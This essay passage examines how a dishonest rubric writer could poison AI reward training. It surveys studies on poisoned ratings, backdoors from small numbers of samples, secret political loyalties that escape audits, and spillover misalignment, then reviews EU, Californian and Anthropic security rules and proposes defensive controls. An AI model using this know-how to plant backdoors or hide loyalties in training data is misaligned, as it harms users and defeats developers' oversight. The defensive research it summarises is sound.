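This is a simplification because it treats the strength of each push as constant, while in real training the strengths change as the model changes. Nobody has published measurements of $a$ or $c$ for one author's rubrics, but researchers have measured how much corrupted data of other kinds it takes to change a model.

### Poisoned ratings

In 2023, before laboratories widely used rubrics as rewards, contractors mostly compared pairs of answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest rater could do in that job. Their attacker writes prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one, aiming to create a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a secret cue appears. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by corrupting part of a public Anthropic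 dataset of about 42,500 rated conversations.

Corrupting 212 of the conversations, or 0.5%, was enough to mislead the reward model. When the cue was present, the smaller of the two reward models picked the safer answer 43% of the time, down from 73%. Without the cue, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong.

The final model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the conversations, or 2,100. During reinforcement learning the model writes new answers, which the attacker can neither choose nor rate. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that training can withstand some false ratings because honest raters often disagree. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3%, but it carried over poorly to other topics. All these figures assume that nobody checks the ratings.

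A rubric author doesn't have to corrupt a reward model, because the judge applies her criteria directly. But her criteria apply only to her own prompts, whereas the corrupted reward model misjudged answers to any prompt with the cue. The 0.5% figure is more relevant to annotators whose decisions train a judge, as the decisions of Surge's annotators did for Meta.

### When the number matters more than the share

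Rando and Tramèr used a dataset of fixed size, so they could not cleanly separate the effect of the share of planted examples from that of their number. Hardly any contractor writes five percent of a large laboratory's data, but this is reassuring only if the attack depends on the share rather than the number.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when their input contained a cue, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250-document attack worked about equally well on the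 largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the corrupted documents made up only 0.00016% of their data.

The same held in fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written answers. In these tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of corrupted examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues mention that contractors could be a way into this stage, but call the practical feasibility "less well studied".

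The clean data probably gave little protection because it never contained the cue, so it taught the model nothing about how to respond to the cue. In the terms used above, $c$ was close to zero.

Producing gibberish on cue is also simple to learn. In a related test, the cue made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

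More complicated behaviour seems to need far more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained one model to produce a fixed phrase on cue and others to favour a particular politician in certain conversations. The fixed phrase took fewer than 900 training examples, while the political loyalty took about 60,000.

The table divides each amount by 40 to show how many people as productive as the doctor it would take to supply the material.

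| What changed | Corrupted material | People at 40 pieces each |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model misjudges harmful answers on cue (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 rated conversations | 5 |
| A final model complies with harmful requests on cue (Rando and Tramèr) | About 2,100 rated conversations | 53 |
| The same, for one topic (Rando and Tramèr) | About 1,300 rated conversations | 32 |
| A pretrained model writes gibberish on cue (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 6 |
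| A model produces a fixed phrase on cue (Lamerton and Roger) | Under 900 examples | 22 |
| A model secretly favours one politician (Lamerton and Roger) | About 60,000 conversations, including counterexamples | 1,500 |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because a rubric isn't equivalent to a conversation or a web page. A rater can compare two answers in minutes, so one person could supply 212 comparisons in about a week. A rubric takes much longer to write, but the judge may apply it to 16 answers each time its prompt comes up in training.

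None of these experiments corrupted a rubric, and there seems to be no published experiment that plants a hidden objective through prompt-specific rubrics alone. Ding and colleagues came close, but they rewrote a shared rubric that decided every label. In their survey, Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as something the trained model does, by overfitting to one imperfect list of criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-written rubrics, also treats the answering model as the attacker, and did not include a full training run. The evidence for what a dishonest rubric author could do is therefore indirect, and much stronger for some effects than for others.

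### Lower quality: strong evidence, small effect

A rubric author can make a model slightly worse with access only to her own tasks. Studies that trained models on rubrics have repeatedly found that flawed criteria have this effect. One person's effect on the whole model would be small. If all 40 of the doctor's rubrics were worthless, the laboratory would lose the use of 0.3% of its prompts.

Ordinary judging errors are far more common than that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that the weak judge in Mahmoud's study wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical decisions and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. With a judge like that, the effect of 40 bad rubrics would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors. The contractor told Cox that choosing the worst answers probably made little difference, which is likely true of this kind of sabotage.

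Heart-rhythm questions are the exception, because the laboratory would lose a fifth of its material on that subject. It might then notice that the model was weak there and order more rubrics, perhaps from the same doctor.

### A slant on one subject: plausible but untested at this scale

A contributor would need to write or review a good share of the rubrics on irregular heartbeats to make the model favour one drug for them. The mechanism is well supported. Wang and colleagues taught a small model irrelevant habits with a bonus of 0.5, and a bonus of 0.3 also worked in the runs they repeated. The invented product line in the heartburn rubric is worth 0.2, so a single criterion can come fairly close to the bonuses they tested. The main difference is that their bonus applied to every prompt.

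Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to give bad professional advice. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field at a time: health, law, car maintenance or computer code. The model learned to earn nearly the maximum reward in every field but health. Here too, the corrupt standard applied to every prompt.

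The models also began to behave maliciously or unethically outside the field they were trained on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and it then suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar spread in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, compared with under 5% before. The problem was worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also affected answers to everyday questions about other people.

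Such spillover makes careless or malicious rubrics more dangerous than their subject suggests, but it would work against someone who wanted to promote a drug quietly, because a model that recommends bank robbery gets attention. Favouring one acceptable drug over another might not cause spillover, since it isn't clearly wrong advice, but nobody seems to have tested that with rubrics. The OpenAI team also found that the amount of spillover depends on how much of the training data is incorrect, which helps a laboratory if only one contributor is dishonest.

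Several things could stop the doctor before then. A second heart specialist might object to the criterion, or the vendor might notice the same preference across her 40 rubrics. For the criterion to work, the model must also already name the drug occasionally. If it does so in one answer in a thousand, most groups of 16 answers will contain none that name it.

A laboratory can also look for the habit during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent with tools for searching and analysing training logs, and did not tell it what bias they had added. The agent detected the exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, while two simpler monitors each missed it in three. But in those runs, traces of the bias appeared throughout the log. A slant confined to 200 prompts in 12,519 would leave far fewer traces, and the agent might have to examine one specialty at a time to find it.

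### A backdoor: shown with other kinds of training data

To plant a backdoor, a contributor has to influence both the prompt and the standard for judging answers, because the model has to see the cue during training. Many contributors can influence both. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote each prompt and rated the answers, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that splitting those jobs between people would make the process more robust. Rubric projects also often have one author write both the prompt and the rubric, as Surge did for Meta, though Mercor's reviewers approved each APEX prompt first.

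Even a saboteur who controls both can reward only answers that the model produces. *ImpossibleRubrics* gives a small example of this limit for good behaviour. In 5 of 18 test situations, none of a model's five answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. The same limit applies to sabotage, because a model with good safety training will seldom write the harmful answer that the saboteur's rubric is designed to reward. Backdoors can still be planted through reinforcement learning, however. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted one with about 200 corrupted examples, roughly 2% of the training set, in a system where a program checked the answers.

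The contributor's ideal answers may be a bigger risk than her rubrics. On many projects she writes both, and a laboratory could use the answers for fine-tuning. The model would then imitate her text directly, which is much closer to what Souly and colleagues tested. Laboratories don't publish which ideal answers they use for fine-tuning, so it is unknown how often a contributor could influence a model this way.

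Later training might weaken or remove a backdoor, but a laboratory can't rely on that. Souly's team calls the earlier research on this question inconclusive.

### A concealed general loyalty: no direct evidence

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a person or organisation while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. The models encouraged extreme acts that would help a chosen politician, but only in conversations with users who already held certain extreme views. At all three sizes tested, up to 32 billion parameters, the models did this in about 70% of the intended conversations. When the researchers swapped in other politicians, the rate was at most 1%.

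A general loyalty would have to affect the model's behaviour across many subjects and situations, and these experiments did not produce one. Even the narrow version took 60,000 conversations in which the researchers, with help from other models, had written the assistant's exact replies. The loyalty was also fragile. When an automated auditor improvised conversations with three models trained on a more diluted mixture, it found the behaviour in at most 3% of conversations.

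A rubric author has far less access than that. To create a general loyalty, she would have to reward favouritism on subjects she never writes about. Honest rubrics on those subjects would penalise it heavily, because favouring one politician in answers about tax law or foreign policy would conflict with their criteria for accuracy and balance. Someone who edits a shared rubric, the judge's instructions or a large part of the training data would have a better chance, but nobody has shown that even they could create a general loyalty through rubrics.

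Tests of the finished model might miss what a contributor had planted. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured failed to find the loyalty with any of five standard techniques. When they knew his name, the most successful technique was asking the model directly, which worked in at most 17% of attempts.

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of 100 conversations for concerning content. When an eighth of the data was corrupt, five of the seven conversations rated most concerning were corrupt. When about 3% of the data was corrupt, one of the three rated most concerning was. But the corrupt conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor can easily recognise. A criterion that gives credit for naming a well-known heart drug would be harder to recognise because it looks like ordinary medicine.

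### Hundreds of other contributors

The usual reply to worries about one bad contributor is that hundreds of other people write for the same project and the laboratory trains on all of their work, which dilutes any one person's influence. This is a good answer for overall quality and a better one for an attempt to plant a general loyalty in the model. Random mistakes by different authors partly cancel out, and honest criteria on thousands of subjects counteract any habit that makes answers worse. The 5% threshold for poisoned ratings supports this, at least for a broad backdoor.

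Dilution protects much less when the other contributors write about different subjects. Ten thousand rubrics on skin conditions and childhood fevers do little to correct a preference for one heart drug over another. In a small specialty, the vendor may have only a few qualified people, who write most of the rubrics and perhaps review each other's.

The doctor's share also changes when someone else uses her work. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, so 40 rubrics would have been 1.1% of that set. *Autorubric* trained on about 320 prompts from *AdvancedIF*, and 40 would have been more than 12% of those. Reuse also carries a bad criterion into models its author never worked on. At least three research groups, including Wang and colleagues, have trained models with criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, which was meant as a test. Mahmoud and colleagues took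 their rubrics from a collection that another group has also used. These were small research models, and there is no sign of sabotage in either collection.

Authors could also work together, or one person could work under several names. One man told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He wanted wages, but a cap of 5% of a specialty per account would not have limited him. No source describes contributors colluding to slant rubrics. Mercor pays people for referring colleagues, so it should at least have a record of who recruited whom.

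The next table uses the same invented numbers to show how influence grows with a person's role. It assumes that one reviewer covers the whole specialty, an arrangement inferred for small projects rather than documented.

| Who | Rubrics within reach | Share of the whole set | Share of the specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 40 | 0.3% | 20% |
| Three authors working together | 120 | 1% | 60% |
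| The specialty's only reviewer | 200 | 1.6% | 100% |
| A project lead who writes everyone's instructions | 12,519 | 100% | 100% |

The reviewer is in a much stronger position than the author, though she may come from the same pool of contractors. She can add a line to any of the 200 rubrics. The slant would then appear under five authors' names, so comparing each author's rubrics with everyone else's wouldn't identify her, but an edit log that records her changes separately would. She could also do harm without adding anything, by approving one author's slanted criteria and deleting the other authors' objections.

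A project lead can influence the most rubrics, but hundreds of contributors see the instructions, and some may ask why they should give credit for one product. They may instead assume that the client wants this and follow the instructions. In that case, five honest heart specialists would deliver 200 slanted rubrics, and each could review the others' work and find that it followed the instructions.

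## What security rules require of people who write rubrics

Security rules for AI laboratories mainly protect a model's parameters, because anyone who copies them has the model. The rules call these parameters weights, which are different from the weights in a rubric. For the most part, the published rules require screening only for people who can reach the parameters. The doctor with 40 heart-rhythm rubrics has no such access, although her criteria influence what the parameters become. But the European rules also require checks on training data, whoever wrote it.

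### Europe's code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most capable models. Those that sign the code must decide which attackers to defend against, and they must include insiders. The code defines an insider threat as a hostile operation by people or AI systems with access to an organisation's sensitive resources, or an accidental leak of a model. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A freelance doctor working through a vendor might fit the definition, if a rubric project counts as a sensitive resource. The only accident the definition covers is the leak of a model, so it wouldn't include a doctor who was merely careless.

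Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have read or write access to unreleased parameters, or to the systems that manage this access, and on those who might reasonably obtain it. The rule covers contractors, but nearly all rubric authors are exempt because they lack this access. A lawyer could argue that the doctor has a kind of write access, because training on her criteria changes the parameters, and that under the code's own terms it should be read in light of its purpose. But that argument would also require background checks on everyone whose web page ends up in the pretraining data.

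Contributors who search for prompts that an unreleased model fails on come closer to having access to its parameters. Signatories must explicitly authorise each person who has access to unreleased parameters through an interface, and review those permissions at least every six months. It's unclear whether typing questions into a chat window counts as such access. Even if it does, authorising someone needn't involve checking their background.

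One duty in the code doesn't depend on access. Signatories must check training data for signs of tampering, or achieve the same aim another way, to reduce the risk of sabotage. The code doesn't mention rubrics, but they should count as training data because they determine the reward. A developer could try to argue that the term means only text that a model imitates.

This duty is much vaguer than the ones that protect parameters. The code specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security for stored parameters, but it gives no method or sample size for checking training data and no rule about who should do it. A developer could scan its files for corruption, find none and claim to have complied, without a second doctor reading any of the rubrics. The code suggests blinding graders and reporting how often they agree, but only for tests of a model's risks. An expert who grades answers in such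 a test may therefore face a stricter check than one who writes rubrics for training.

The code also covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and the manipulation of large populations. A model with a secret political loyalty might qualify, but one biased toward a certain heart drug probably wouldn't, even though a single contributor could introduce that bias much more easily.

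Signing the code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may shape what people expect of developers worldwide, in which case its one line on tampering could matter outside Europe too.

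### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to write, implement and publish their own safety frameworks, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says a framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the provision in nearly the same words.

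The law covers "modification" as well as theft, so it would clearly apply to an employee who secretly edited the parameters. A slanted rubric is different because the laboratory itself authorises the training run that changes the model. The law doesn't list checks on training data separately, though a developer could describe them among its measures against catastrophic risk. This provision also doesn't specify whom to screen, since it requires a developer to describe its practices but lets the developer choose them.

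Contributors also seem to fall outside the law's whistleblower protection, which an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes as being for employees. If the workers suing Mercor win, a court may find that they are employees, but of Mercor rather than the laboratory. Under the European code's broader wording, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a developer doesn't retaliate against "any person" who tells the authorities about systemic risks learned through work for the developer. A contributor could fit that description, but the code gives non-retaliation as an example, not a firm duty.

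### Anthropic's policy and its contractors

Anthropic has published enough for readers to compare its policy with its practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and Anthropic's record does not show what they ask of their vendors.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. The protections aim to prevent misuse and to stop people from illicitly obtaining the models' parameters (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). That month, the company also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). A contributor acting for a foreign intelligence service would belong to the second group.

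Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 describe some useful controls, but none for expert-written data. Access to model parameters would need approval from more than one person, and software packages would carry a record of their origin. The plans also include an insider-threat programme for employees. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's sources of training data.

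Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The search would also cover training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document on how Anthropic's models should behave. This is evidence that laboratories guard more than the parameters. But Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public targets, not hard commitments, and a rubric criterion that gives credit for naming a well-known heart drug might not conflict with anything in the constitution.

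Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists an AI system poisoning the training data of future models as one route to sabotage. According to NDTV (2026), Anthropic said the same month that it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially difficult to catch.

In August 2026, Anthropic published another Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired. It had not considered the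 platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

A few contractors at data-labelling vendors also exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the route had been open for several weeks.

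Both incidents concern the use of models. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the unfiltered conversations its staff reviewed, and The Next Web reports no tampering with ratings or rubrics. But vendors that couldn't keep out someone seeking a chemical weapon probably wouldn't have stopped a qualified doctor who was taking money from a drug company.

| | Who has duties | What leads to screening | Protection of training data |
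|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developers of the most capable models that sign | Access, or likely access, to unreleased parameters or the systems that manage it | Checks for tampering, by no specified method |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Each developer decides and describes its practice | Not a listed item |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | For feedback contractors, the vendors' own hiring rules | A goal of searching logs for data that conflicts with its constitution |

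### Missing rules and private practice

A laboratory may have more safeguards than it publishes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Europe's code also lets them publish a summary with sensitive details removed, although the EU's AI Office gets the full framework. Private contracts between laboratories and vendors might also require vetting or a second review. A published framework that never mentions contributors is therefore weak evidence that nobody checks them.

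The Anthropic case shows that it is also unsafe to assume a laboratory has strict private arrangements. For months, an outsider could have supposed that Anthropic had them for its feedback contractors, but when the company checked, it found that many vendors' arrangements were weak. The disclosure covers only one laboratory, and others may have done better or may not have checked.

General security guidance has begun to treat the data itself as something to protect. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, names data poisoning as a risk that distinguishes AI from ordinary software. But this guidance is general, so a vendor must still decide what precautions to take with a part-time contributor, such as a cardiologist who writes three rubrics a week.

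### Controls that fit rubric writing

Banks and software companies have long used most of the controls in the next table. We can only infer how they would work on rubrics, because nobody has published a trial of these controls against a dishonest rubric author.

| Control | Helps most against | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identity checks | Impostors, rented accounts | Low per person | Useless against the real expert, and creates files worth stealing |
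| A separate approver for every change | Careless authors, lone saboteurs | A small part of the writing time | The approver may defer to the author or work with them |
| An independent second author | Careless, malicious or coerced authors | Roughly doubles the writing cost | Needs a second specialist |
| Random assignment of prompts and reviewers | Saboteurs who choose their tasks or their reviewer | Almost nothing | Weak when few people cover a field |
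| A record of who wrote, edited and approved each line | Saboteurs, mainly after discovery | Low | Identifies an account, not who was typing |
| Removing one person's work and retraining | Any kind of insider, after discovery | Computing time and new rubrics | Someone must first identify the person |
| A confidential way to report threats | Coerced contributors | Staff time | Frightened people may stay silent |

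It is already common for a second person to approve a rubric, but the reviewer's own edits should need approval too. This control matters most for shared rubrics and project-wide instructions. The European code also calls for periodic integrity tests of personnel. A vendor could test its reviewers by slipping slanted rubrics into their queue.

Random assignment does little to reduce the doctor's share, because with only five heart specialists, each still writes about a fifth of the rubrics. It does more to prevent collusion. If she and a colleague could choose to review each other, the colleague could approve all 40 of her rubrics. If her rubrics were randomly assigned among the other four specialists, the colleague would get about ten and honest reviewers would see the rest. Projects in which contributors write their own prompts can randomise only who reviews the rubrics.

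### What a second author costs

At the earlier figures of ten hours a rubric and $90 an hour, each rubric costs $900 in pay. Writing second versions for all 12,519 prompts would cost about $11.3 million. A random 5% would cost about $563,000. If the doctor had slanted all 40 of her rubrics, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 87\%$$

If she had slanted only five, the chance would fall to 23%. The second author would also have to produce something different enough for the vendor to notice.

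For $180,000, about a third of the price of that sample, the vendor could get a second version of all 200 heart-rhythm rubrics. It can decide which specialties need second versions by looking for those in which a few people wrote most of the material, without having to suspect anyone.

However, these fields also have the fewest experts who could write the second versions. If the same five doctors wrote them, each would have 40 more rubrics to write, which would take another ten weeks of full-time work. They might refuse, or the project might close before they finished. A laboratory could bring in doctors from outside the project, but that would cost more and cause a delay.

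A cheaper option is to have the second doctor write only an outline. Before seeing the rubric, she would spend perhaps an hour per prompt listing what a good answer needs, which comes to $18,000 for all 200 prompts. Comparing her list with the rubric should expose a missing warning, and the line about the product would stand out because her list wouldn't include it. The outline would be a poor test of weights or exact figures. Mercor's from-scratch checks of its agent benchmark suggest that independent work can find faults that review misses.

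### Removing one person's work

If a vendor learns that one of its rubric writers, a doctor, took money to promote a drug, it first needs a list of everything she wrote, edited or approved, including ideal answers and decisions used to train a judge model. Only a log kept from the start can supply that list. The European code's safety chapter requires developers to keep documents on matters such as the model's architecture and safety tests for ten years, but it doesn't require records of who wrote the training data.

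The laboratory would then have to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the first of her rubrics was used. About one prompt in 313 was hers, so in a shuffled run it would have to repeat nearly all the training. Other specialists would also have to write replacements for her rubrics. If her rubrics had helped to train a rubric generator, the laboratory would have to retrain the generator too and then replace the rubrics it had written.

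Before spending that much, the laboratory could train two small models, one with her rubrics and one without, and count how often each names the drug. A difference in that count is easier to measure than a small change in general quality. The test could still miss a bias that only a larger model would learn.

### Closer watching of contributors

Some vendors may find it easier to monitor contributors more closely than to pay for more doctors. But closer monitoring would put more strain on honest contributors and would not reveal a bribe. Workers suing over their employment status could also cite the monitoring as evidence.

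A vendor might ask about debts, family abroad or past convictions to find contributors whom someone could easily bribe or threaten. But anyone who obtained the answers could use them to choose whom to blackmail, and one such vendor lost contributors' personal data in March 2026. Screening this way would also disadvantage people who took up this work because they were short of money.

Comparing two versions of a rubric doesn't require screenshots or bank details. This is a good reason to spend first on checking the text, and to limit personal checks to confirming that the person at the keyboard is the expert the vendor hired. The vendor can delete the photograph used for each check and keep only the result.

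Such text checks might catch a line that a coerced doctor planted, but she would still need a safe way to report the threat, ideally to someone outside the team that assigns her work. The European code already calls for secure channels for third parties to report security issues, and for training in recognising and reporting insider threats. A laboratory could open both to its vendors' contributors without waiting for a new law.
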